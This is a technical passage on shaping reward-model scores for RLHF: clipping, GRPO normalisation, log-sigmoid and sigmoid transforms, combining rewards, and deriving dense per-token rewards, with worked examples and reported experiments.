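Clipping replaces any score above an upper limit with that limit, and any score below a lower limit with that lower limit. This stops the policy from gaining more reward by pushing scores above the upper limit. Fu and colleagues tried several upper limits in PPO, including 5.0. Lowering the upper limit reduced the reward model's score but improved the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge preferred the policy's response to the one from the model before reinforcement learning. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

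Moving limits worked much worse. When Fu and colleagues clipped scores to within one standard deviation of a running mean, the policy won essentially none of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts. A likely reason is that the mean and the upper limit both rise as the policy learns to earn higher scores.

Even with fixed limits, clipping gives all responses above the upper limit the same reward, so training does not favor the best of them. The scores also need a per-prompt baseline before clipping, because the limits would otherwise affect some prompts more than others.

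### Group normalisation in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm without a value function. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and GRPO whitens their scores within that group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely each response becomes. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the four example scores belong to one prompt, their advantages are the whitened values calculated earlier. Subtracting the group mean removes the prompt's shift, but dividing by the group's standard deviation is more controversial.

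The objection first concerned tasks with checkable answers, where each response gets a reward of 1 or 0. If a share p of the responses is correct, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). In a group of eight, this is 0.50 with four correct answers and 0.33 with one or seven. Dividing by it therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts about 1.5 times as much weight as prompts of medium difficulty. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a 2025 variant, leaves out the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with such rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. Without the division, the policy therefore learns most from prompts where its answers are split between right and wrong. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose answers all have the same reward.

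Dividing by the group's standard deviation seems to have only a modest effect on checkable tasks. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured the scaling factor in training with groups of eight and found it about 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. The number of updates differed more. An update requires a group with both right and wrong answers, and the hardest prompts produced one only 2.1 times per run, compared with 5.3 for easy prompts. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on school maths problems for 80 steps. Removing both the division and GRPO's length normalisation raised accuracy from 52.6% to 52.9% with one random seed and to 54.4% with another, an average gain smaller than the difference between the seeds. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds that discarding groups with identical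 scores biases the advantages in the remaining groups, and that the division rescales this bias without removing it.

The problem is more serious with a scalar reward model, because its scores almost never tie. Suppose four responses to another prompt are equally good and score 1.00, 1.01, 1.05 and 1.02, where the differences are noise. These numbers have the same pattern as 4, 5, 9 and 6 at a hundredth of the size, so GRPO gives them identical advantages. The table shows the advantage of the top response in each group for different choices of divisor:

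| Divisor | Scores 4, 5, 9, 6 | Scores 1.00, 1.01, 1.05, 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Group's own standard deviation | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| No division | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of all eight scores | 1.06 | 0.01 |

The extreme case is a group of two responses. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that dividing by the group's standard deviation then keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

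*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the problem by treating each score as a true value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the scores are reliable, but it amplifies the noise when they are noisy and close together. To test this, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6%. On a creative writing test, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the responses also became slightly more varied. GPT-4o judged the chat responses. However, a version of the method that also rewarded variety lost 0.9 points on the creative writing test without the division. On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. The evidence favors dropping the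 division for noisy scores, but it comes from one paper and one reward model.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related bound. Other things being equal, halving the reward variance for a prompt doubles the minimum noise in GRPO's update, measured by squared error. But dividing by the standard deviation scales the useful part of that prompt's update and its noise by the same factor, so no single prompt becomes noisier relative to its own signal. The harm comes from averaging over many prompts, because the uninformative ones count as much as the rest.

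Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* warns that dropping the division makes the size of the updates depend on the raw reward scale and on which prompts are in the batch. As a compromise, it suggests subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as in the last row of the table. This keeps the difference between informative and uninformative groups. But shifts in scores between prompts inflate the standard deviation if it is computed from raw scores, so it is safer to subtract each group's mean first.

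### The log-sigmoid transform

The methods so far either leave differences in proportion or cut them off at a limit. Wang and colleagues derive a smoother transform by asking what the policy should do. They label a response "good" if people would prefer it to some reference response. The ideal assistant would then write each response with the probability that the reference policy would have written it, given that it is good. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to

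π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

To control how strongly the policy favors good responses, they raise the second factor to the power 1/β. For a reward u, the ideal policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · e^(u/β). The two expressions match if e^u equals P(good | x, y), so the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of beating a reference response with score r_ref is sigmoid(r − r_ref), which gives

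u(x, y) = log sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the transformed scores, because the constant cancels in r − r_ref. The slope of the transform is 1 − sigmoid(r − r_ref), the same weight that appears in the pairwise loss. It is close to 1 far below the reference and close to 0 far above it. Raising a response's score from 2 points below the reference to the reference increases the transformed score by 1.43, while raising it from 2 points above to 4 points above adds only 0.11.

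Wang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but the raw scores differ by 2.3. With β at 1, the ideal policy for the raw scores raises the probability of the second response relative to the first by a factor of 10, compared with 1.01 for the transformed scores. At a β of 0.1, the factors are about 11 billion and 1.09. The reward model is unlikely to distinguish such responses reliably, so the raw scores make the policy strongly favor one response because of what may be an error.

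### Choosing the reference score

If the reference score is too low, nearly every response scores far above it, and raising the score further adds little reward. If it is too high, every response scores far below it, where the transform almost equals the raw score minus a constant and so has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that the policy can reach and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions.

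For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response. A refusal would be a poor standard for helpfulness, so they instead used the 85th percentile of the scores for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses to each prompt and trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 85th percentile is the mean plus 1.04 standard deviations.

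If the example scores of 4, 5, 9 and 6 were typical of one prompt, the reference would be 7.94 and the transformed scores would be −3.96, −2.99, −0.30 and −2.07. The best response's lead over the second-best would shrink from 3 to 1.78, while the third-best response's lead over the worst would hardly change, from 1 to 0.97.

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, using reward models with 220 million parameters and PPO at many values of β. A larger reward model and a prompted language model served as judges. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, for both goals and according to both judges. These comparisons were between policies at the same divergence, so a weaker effective penalty can't explain the gain. The policies trained on the transformed reward also produced fewer responses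 with very high or very low scores, and made less use of shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

The reference score is essential. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid without it, which is the same as setting it to 0 for every prompt, the policy did worse than one trained on the raw scores.

### Combining several rewards

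A developer may have separate reward models for different qualities, for example helpfulness and harmlessness, and usually combines them by taking a weighted sum of their scores. Adding a constant to one model's scores doesn't affect how the sum compares responses, but the model with the larger spread of scores dominates, so it makes sense to whiten each model's scores before choosing the weights. A weighted sum also lets a very high score for one quality make up for a low score for another.

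Adding log-sigmoid rewards makes this much harder, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities:

log P(helpful) + log P(harmless) = log[P(helpful) · P(harmless)]

If the two judgments are independent for a given response, the product of their probabilities is the probability that the response is good in both ways. The sum of the transformed rewards therefore acts like a logical AND. In an example by Wang and colleagues, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores, measured relative to their references, add up to 4.39 for both responses. The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward favors the first, more balanced response.

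The independence assumption can fail. If a false medical claim makes an answer both unhelpful and harmful, the same readers will tend to object on both counts. When the answer has a 90% chance of being judged good on each count and the two judgments always agree, the probability that both are good is 90%. Assuming independence gives 81%, so the transform penalises the response twice for the same fault.

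In tests with both rewards, Wang and colleagues compared the sum of the transformed rewards with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. With the transformed sum, more of the policy's responses beat the starting policy's median on both qualities, both in PPO and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. The gain appeared even near the starting policy, where over-optimisation is slight, so they attribute it mainly to the AND effect. However, this measure favours balanced improvement, and a developer who cares much more about one quality would judge the results differently. Weights have no clear meaning in the transformed sum, so the developer instead raises the reference score for the quality that needs more attention. Wang and colleagues did this by using the 75th percentile for helpfulness in PPO and the median for harmlessness.

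Rewards can also be multiplied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* multiplied a reward model's score by a measure of how different a response is from the others in its group. This gave a length-adjusted win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 53.2% for adding the whitened values, with similar results on the other tests. Multiplication avoids choosing weights, but adding a constant to the scores can change which response ranks higher, so the score needs a meaningful zero and should not be negative. Suppose response A has a score of 2.0 and a diversity of 0.5, while B has 1.5 and 1.0. The products are 1.0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B ranks higher. After subtracting 3 from both scores, the products are −0.5 for A and −1.5 for B, so A ranks higher.

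For Llama 2, Meta scored each response with one of two reward models instead of adding their scores. It used the safety score for risky prompts and for responses that the safety model scored low, and the helpfulness score for everything else. This rule prevents a high helpfulness score from offsetting a low safety score, but the reward can jump when a small change in the response changes which score is used.

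### Limiting both ends with a sigmoid

The log-sigmoid reward can never exceed 0, but it has no lower limit. A response 20 points below the reference still earns about −20. Fu and colleagues propose using the sigmoid without the logarithm, averaged over M reference responses:

u(x, y) = [sigmoid(r − r_1) + … + sigmoid(r − r_M)] / M

This is the predicted probability that people would prefer the response to one from the reference policy, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The table compares what the policy earns for the same 2-point improvement at different levels:

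| Score relative to the reference | Raw gain | Log-sigmoid gain | Sigmoid gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −4 to −2 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| From −2 to 0 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| From 0 to 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| From 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Training with the log-sigmoid concentrates on improving the policy's worst responses, which have little effect under the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues argue that the sigmoid suits the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the reference policy and so its scores start near the steepest part of the curve. If the reference responses come from a much stronger model, most scores start in the flat lower part and the policy learns slowly.

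Their other argument concerns PPO's value function, which has trouble learning from very large rewards. They prove that the variance of the total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Their experiments use a γ of 0.999, which makes the limit a million, too high for the proof to matter much in practice. A simpler and more convincing argument is that the reward model gives one score per response, and a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25.

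Fu and colleagues compared several methods by training Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through about 33,000 examples. The language model DeepSeek-V3 compared the responses with those of the same model before PPO:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
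| Clipping to one standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Running minimum and maximum, scaled to 0–1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw reward destroyed the policy, so any change that slowed the run down would have looked like a large improvement. The comparison also used the same small KL coefficient, 0.005, throughout. The two best methods both squeeze scores into a range of 0 to 1, which gives the KL penalty more weight relative to the reward. Some of their advantage may therefore come from a stronger effective penalty instead of the shape of the curve. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did, would have separated these two effects.

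The sigmoid outlasted the method based on the running minimum and maximum, whose win rate fell in a second pass through the data. One reference response worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid without a reference was much worse. The predicted preference tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 80% and became unreliable above that. An 80% preference corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference, so a policy can leave the reliable range early in training.

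Further tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data compared the sigmoid only with the raw score. With PPO, raw scores led to over-optimisation or collapse in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, while the sigmoid kept training stable. Qwen3 4B was stable with either. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3 4B, it ended slightly higher with raw scores, at 84% compared with 81% with the sigmoid.

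Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's lack of a value function. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which partly undoes the transform. The sigmoid turns leads of 4 and 5 points over the reference into 0.982 and 0.993, and GRPO then enlarges that small difference again. In a group of two, no increasing transform would have any effect.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training. DPO did about as well or better in several of these tests.

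### Which change to use

For a fixed reward, each formula in the table gives the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for a response, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

| Reward | Factor in the ideal policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, with or without centering | e^(r/β) | None |
| Division by a constant s | e^(r/(sβ)) | Same as multiplying β by s |
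| Division by a prompt's own s(x) | e^(r/(s(x)β)) | A different β for each prompt |
| Clipping above c | e^(min(r, c)/β) | No preference among responses above c |
| Log-sigmoid | sigmoid(r − r_ref)^(1/β) | Little preference far above the reference |
| Sigmoid | e^(sigmoid(r − r_ref)/β) | Little preference far above or far below it |

The row for a prompt's own s(x) is only approximate for GRPO, because the standard deviation changes as the policy does. The sigmoid's limits still allow strong preferences when β is small. The ideal policy can favor the best response over the worst by an extra factor of up to e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5 and about 485 million when β is 0.05.

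For PPO with one reward model, a sensible start is to subtract the mean score of the reference texts and divide by a fixed standard deviation. This makes the KL coefficient β easier to reuse across reward models and doesn't otherwise change the objective. For GRPO with a scalar reward model, it makes sense to subtract the group's mean and test a run without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

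The nonlinear transforms are worth the extra reference responses when high scores have proved unreliable. The log-sigmoid is the better choice if the policy still gives bad answers to some prompts, or if a response must meet several requirements at once. The sigmoid is better suited to PPO runs with an unstable value function. Both transforms change the effective strength of the KL penalty, so the developer needs to retune β and compare the resulting policies at similar KL divergences.

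## Getting per-token rewards from a whole-response score

However the developer rescales the score, it still comes only once, at the end of the response, and doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it. OpenAI's 2017 agents had an easier task because they received a learned reward at every time step.

Suppose the policy answers the egg question with "Six minutes, idiot". This is five tokens: "Six", "minutes", the comma, "idiot" and the end marker, EOS. The reward model scores the response 1.0, because the correct time outweighs the insult. If the value function still predicts 0.4 at every position, the score is higher than predicted, so PPO makes all five tokens more likely, including "idiot". Over many samples, polite answers with higher scores should become more likely than rude ones. A dense reward, which gives many tokens a reward of their own, is meant to make this happen sooner.

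### Why the scores at earlier tokens are unreliable

The scalar head can compute a number at every token in the same forward pass, so dense rewards might seem to be available already. But the standard loss uses only the number at the last token. Its gradient reaches earlier hidden states through attention, which trains them to supply information to the last position. It never trains them to give a sensible score when the head reads them directly. (Mean pooling, which averages the token scores, does train every position, though not to predict the final score.)

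In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Alex Nikulkov of Meta measured the effect by comparing the scores halfway through both responses in a pair. Seven standard reward models scored the preferred response higher 48% to 60% of the time there, compared with 84% to 94% at the end. The earlier scores were also erratic. In the model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the average squared change from one token to the next was 9.18, which corresponds to jumps of about 3 points. A 3-point gap between two final scores would mean a predicted 95% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

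Reward models score partial responses poorly mainly because they are trained only at the last token, though the first half of a response may also contain too little information. In *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025), Maystre, Barello and colleagues trained small text classifiers in two ways. On a set of news articles, a classifier trained only at the last token identified the topic from the first four tokens 54.4% of the time, while one trained at every token did so 80.0% of the time. Both were 94.8% accurate on the full text.

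### Dividing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid the earlier scores altogether. They take the attention weights that the last position assigns to each token in the reward model's final layer, average them over the attention heads, and rescale them to add up to 1 over the response. Each token then receives its share of the final score:

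reward for token t = α_t · r(x, y)

where α_t is the token's weight. The reward model has already computed these weights, so the method costs almost nothing.

In the egg example, the weights might be 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.20. The insult strongly affects the score, so it has the highest weight and gets the largest reward. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score, a limitation Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The sign is partly arbitrary, because comparisons don't determine the level of the scores. If we subtracted 3 from every score, this response would score −2.0, and the helpful "Six" would receive −0.60.

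Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, add that the final layer shows only the last step of the computation, because earlier layers have already moved information between tokens. In their film review example, the attention method gave a large reward to the closing full stop and almost none to important earlier words.

Chan and colleagues compared attention with equal shares, which contain no information about individual tokens. The table shows the average reward during PPO training:

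| Task | All reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, most of the gain came from spreading the reward equally across tokens. This effect may not be reliable, because when Cao and colleagues ran the dialogue task with the same code, the policy trained on equal shares had a final test score of 6.17, compared with 6.93 for the policy trained on a single final reward.

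### Differences between successive scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, do use the earlier scores of an ordinary reward model. Each token's reward is the change in score when it is added:

reward for token t = r(x, y_1…y_t) − r(x, y_1…y_(t−1))

The head reads the hidden states from one forward pass, so this method also adds very little computation. These are invented scores for the egg example:

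| Token | Score up to this token | Reward at the end only | Share by attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.4 | | | |
| Six | 1.6 | 0 | 0.30 | +1.2 |
| minutes | 2.2 | 0 | 0.10 | +0.6 |
| , | 2.1 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| idiot | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | −1.2 |
| EOS | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.1 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The insult now has a negative reward. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the differences between them, so the arbitrary level of the scores doesn't matter here.

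The differences add up to 0.6 because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first and last:

(1.6 − 0.4) + (2.2 − 1.6) + (2.1 − 2.2) + (0.9 − 2.1) + (1.0 − 0.9) = 1.0 − 0.4

Such a sum telescopes, meaning that the intermediate scores cancel. For a response of any length, it equals the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so subtracting it shifts all their totals by the same amount.

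The rewards from token t to the end sum to the final score minus the score just before token t. For "idiot", this is 1.0 − 2.1 = −1.1. The prefix score therefore serves as a baseline, as PPO's value function normally does. Difference rewards help only if the algorithm gives tokens separate advantages. GRPO usually gives all tokens of a response the same advantage, in which case difference rewards add nothing.

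Li and colleagues trained policies on Nectar, a dataset of questions. With the original LLaMA 7B, difference rewards raised the average score from 1.46 to 3.48. GPT-4 preferred the policy to the supervised model on 59.5% of questions, up from 33.5% with ordinary PPO. The scores also rose with two newer models, but GPT-4's verdicts hardly improved overall. With Llama 3, wins over the supervised model rose from 38.0% to 44.5%, but losses also rose, from 25.5% to 31.5%. The attention method did worse than ordinary PPO with both LLaMA models.

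These rewards are surprisingly helpful given how poor the earlier scores usually are. Li and colleagues tested how much accuracy matters by adding random noise to each token's reward, as large as the normal spread of rewards within the response, and adjusting the last reward to keep the total the same. The policy still earned higher scores than one trained with a single final reward. This shows that the method works despite large errors in individual rewards, as long as their total is correct.

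### When dense rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior if the policy finds a way to collect them without doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a safe form, called potential-based shaping. It assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state and adds this reward for each move:

F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

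For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the discount factor γ is usually 1. Any policy that is best with these extra rewards is also best without them. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the task, adding other kinds of rewards can change which policy is best.

To apply this to the difference method, let Φ be the score of the unfinished response, and set it to 0 once the response is complete. Adding F to the ordinary final reward then gives the differences in the table. At "Six", the extra reward is 1.6 − 0.4. At EOS, it is 0 − 0.9, which turns the final reward of 1.0 into 0.1. Over the whole response, the extra rewards add up to −0.4, the negative of the prompt's score. This sum is the same for every response to the prompt, so the extra rewards can't change which response is best.

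Chan and colleagues also call their method potential-based, but their potential depends on the score of the finished response. A prefix determines that score only if the policy always continues the prefix in the same way. Their result still holds when γ is 1, because the attention shares for each response add up to its original score, so every policy has the same expected reward as before. The shares have to replace the original reward. Adding them to it would double the total and halve the relative strength of the KL penalty.

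The guarantee is easy to break. An insult that lowers the score by 1.2, followed by an apology that raises it by 1.2, should earn nothing overall. If the developer sets a floor of −0.5 on each token's reward, the pair earns 0.7, and the policy can repeat it. Subtracting the average token reward from every token causes a different problem, because it changes the total by an amount that depends on length. If the average is 0.1, every extra 100 tokens lower the total by 10 points.

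Discounting can also change the result. With γ at 0.999, a reward at the end of a 200-token response counts for about 82% as much as the same reward at the start, so moving rewards earlier increases the discounted total. The formula for F corrects for this, but plain differences and attention shares don't.

### Shapley values

Cao and colleagues divide the score with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. They split the response into units, such as phrases, and score versions of it with some units blanked out. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added, taken over all the orders in which the units could be added. For N units, the value of unit i is

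φ_i = Σ [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other units, |S| is the number of units in S, and v(S) is the score with only those units present. Cao and colleagues set v to 0 when no units are present.

In the egg example, suppose "Six minutes" is one unit and the comma and insult are the other, with EOS always present. The first unit alone scores 2.4, the second alone scores −1.2, and both together score 1.0. "Six minutes" adds 2.4 if it comes first and 1.0 − (−1.2) = 2.2 if it comes second, so its average value is 2.3. The insult adds −1.2 if it comes first and −1.4 if it comes second, so its average value is −1.3. The two values add up to the full score of 1.0, as Shapley values always do, so using them as rewards doesn't change the best policy when γ is 1.

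Setting the empty response to 0 makes the individual values depend on the scores' arbitrary level. If every other score rises by 3, the value of each of the two units rises by 1.5, and the insult's value becomes +0.2. Subtracting the score of the prompt alone from the other scores before the calculation avoids this.

The main drawback is the number of scores required, which doubles with each added unit. Five units have 32 possible subsets, and ten have 1,024. To limit this number, Cao and colleagues use single tokens for short responses, phrases from a grammatical parse for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. They also use an approximation called Owen values, which keeps or removes each distant group of units as a whole, so the number of scores grows with the square of the number of units.

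On Reddit summaries, this method averaged a test score of 4.35, compared with 1.60 for ordinary PPO, and its summaries won 61.2% of comparisons judged by a language model. In dialogue, it scored 7.31, compared with 6.93 for PPO, and won 56.3% of comparisons. With equal GPU time on summaries, rewards for phrases did better than the other methods, but rewards for single tokens did worse than the attention method. The equal-time comparison used only one run per method.

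Another weakness is that the reward model must score text full of gaps, unlike the text it was trained on. The choice of filler can matter, as it did in the earlier comparison of EOS with other fillers for a process reward model. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses Shapley values at a coarser level, dividing a reward among several candidate answers to one prompt.

### Training earlier scores to predict the final one

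If the loss trained the earlier scores, the developer could use them directly. A natural target for each is the average final score over possible continuations of the text so far. Suppose three-quarters of the continuations after "Six minutes" end with a score of 2.0 and the rest with −2.0. The score at "minutes" should then be 1.0.

Scores with this property are temporally consistent, meaning that the current prediction equals the average of the possible predictions one token later. Maystre and colleagues turned this condition into a loss for classifiers. The usual approach trains a classifier to predict the final label from every prefix, but that label is a noisy target early in a text. Their loss instead uses a weighted average of the final label and the model's own predictions at later tokens as the target for each prefix. Accuracy on full texts was highest when the targets came from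 5 to 50 tokens ahead on average.

The approach can learn from less data when many openings lead to the same middle, because what the model learns about that middle improves its predictions for all of those openings. Maystre and colleagues prove this for a simple system with a limited number of states. In real text, two different prefixes are never the same state, so a language model has to learn which prefixes are similar.

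After four tokens, Maystre and colleagues' loss gave 81.4% accuracy on the news articles and 33.7% on medical abstracts, compared with 80.0% and 30.5% from training every prefix on the final label. They also trained a small model to predict whether answers to school maths problems would be correct. After eight tokens, it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time. A developer can use its scores in best-of-n sampling by starting twice as many answers as needed, scoring them after ten tokens and finishing only the better half. At the same accuracy, this took 23% to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-n or majority voting.

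### Two extra terms in the pairwise loss

Nikulkov applied the same idea to preference reward models by adding two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. Let r_k be the score at token k and r_K the score at the last token. The terms for one response are

lookahead = Σ (r_k − stop[r_K])², for every k before K

smoothness = Σ (r_(k−1) − stop[r_k])², for every k from 1 to K

where "stop" means that the training code treats the score as a constant. The full loss for a pair is

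loss = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l) + 0.01 · lookahead + 0.1 · smoothness

with both terms summed over the two responses. The lookahead term pulls each earlier score towards the final one. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the ideal r_k is the average final score for that prefix. The smoothness term pulls each score towards the next one. If training worked backwards from the end, it would lead to the same average.

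The two terms match the standard ways to train a value function. The lookahead term is a Monte Carlo loss, which compares each prediction with the reward that eventually arrives. The smoothness term is a temporal-difference loss, which compares each prediction with the next one. The main difference from standard value training is that the reward is the reward model's own final score.

Nikulkov trained models on about 72,000 pairs and tested them on pairs held out from the same dataset. The table gives their accuracy in percent:

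| Starting checkpoint | Standard loss, full response | Standard loss, halfway | Extra terms, full response | Extra terms, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 86.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 | 50.4 | 89.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.7 |
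| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 |

Accuracy on full responses hardly changes, but accuracy halfway through a response rises a lot in models with at least 4 billion parameters. Halfway accuracy also depends heavily on the data. With Llama 3.1 8B trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, accuracy was 66.1% halfway and 72.5% at the end. On RewardBench 2, the extra terms raised the score for most models but lowered it from 72.2 to 71.1 for Qwen3 14B.

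The weights of the extra terms need careful tuning. When the lookahead term was the only one added, raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on full responses from 92.7% to 88.3%. Nikulkov says that accuracy falls more steeply without the stop operation, but the published tables show the reverse, with 90.8% accuracy at a weight of 0.1 when it is left out, so developers have reason to test both versions.

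### Finding the first wrong step

Such scores can show where a response goes wrong. When Nikulkov's model scored a list of Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the error and partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

ProcessBench tests this ability with the task of finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't.

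| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Each step | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Each step | 73.5 |
| Extra loss terms, Llama 3.1 8B, maths data | Final answer | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answer | 43.2 |
| Attention shares, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answer | 24.7 |
| Extra loss terms, Llama 3.1 8B, general preference data | Whole response | 23.7 |

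ImplicitPRM derives token rewards from a model trained with a loss like DPO's. The extra terms improve on it only slightly, and a model of similar size trained on step labels does far better than either method. The last row matters most to a developer with an ordinary preference dataset, because it shows that the extra terms alone don't make a model good at checking mathematical steps.

### One network as reward model and value function

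A reward model that predicts its own final score can also replace PPO's value function. Nikulkov found that a value function copied from a standard reward model needs 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, while one copied from a model trained with the extra terms is accurate from the first step.

The version that needs the least memory and compute keeps the network frozen and uses it for both jobs. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way on eight H100 processors reduced peak memory per processor from 75.1 to 54.8 GB (27%) and the time per step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). The KL divergence was 26% lower, and a separate reward model gave the policy similar scores.

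Another version trains a small LoRA adapter on the shared network. It saves the same memory but takes slightly longer per step, which Nikulkov attributes to an inefficient implementation. A language model judge preferred this version's answers for 33.7% of prompts and ordinary PPO's for 34.3%. For the rest, the judge's verdict was a tie or changed with the order of the answers. The comparison didn't include the frozen version, so the evidence that the frozen version preserves quality is weaker.

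Nikulkov put the KL penalty in the policy's loss instead of the reward so that one network could serve as both the reward model and the value function. If the penalty were in the reward, the value function would also have to predict future penalties, which the reward model was not trained to do.

### Prefix scores depend on who continues the text

The average final score for a prefix depends on which policy writes the rest. Suppose the response so far is "Boil it for six", and the full response will score 2.0 if the next word is "minutes" and −3.0 if it is "hours". The average is 1.75 for a policy that writes "minutes" 95% of the time and "hours" otherwise, but −0.5 for a policy that writes each half the time. A prefix score therefore measures how well the response is likely to score when a particular policy finishes it, which isn't the same as the quality of the words so far.

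Nikulkov's loss fits these averages to the continuations in the training data, so they become outdated as PPO changes the policy. The scores are also imperfect on the original data. In Nikulkov's tests, the remaining error was correlated with the current score, which shouldn't happen if each score were the true average. When the current score was high, the final score tended to be even higher.

Using outdated scores only as a potential doesn't change the best policy, because they cancel in the total reward. If they serve as a frozen value function, their effect depends on the PPO settings. PPO can evaluate a token using the reward that followed, the value function's next prediction, or a mixture of the two. Nikulkov's runs used only the reward that followed, so errors in the value function could make the updates noisier but not bias them. With a mixture, those errors could also bias the updates.

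### Better policies or faster training

If dense rewards leave the best policy unchanged, their benefit must come from how training reaches it. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several simpler learning algorithms, shaping rewards lead to the same updates as starting the learner's predictions of future reward at the potential. By that argument, a good potential helps by giving the learner better initial predictions. Chan and colleagues likewise didn't expect large improvements in the final policy.

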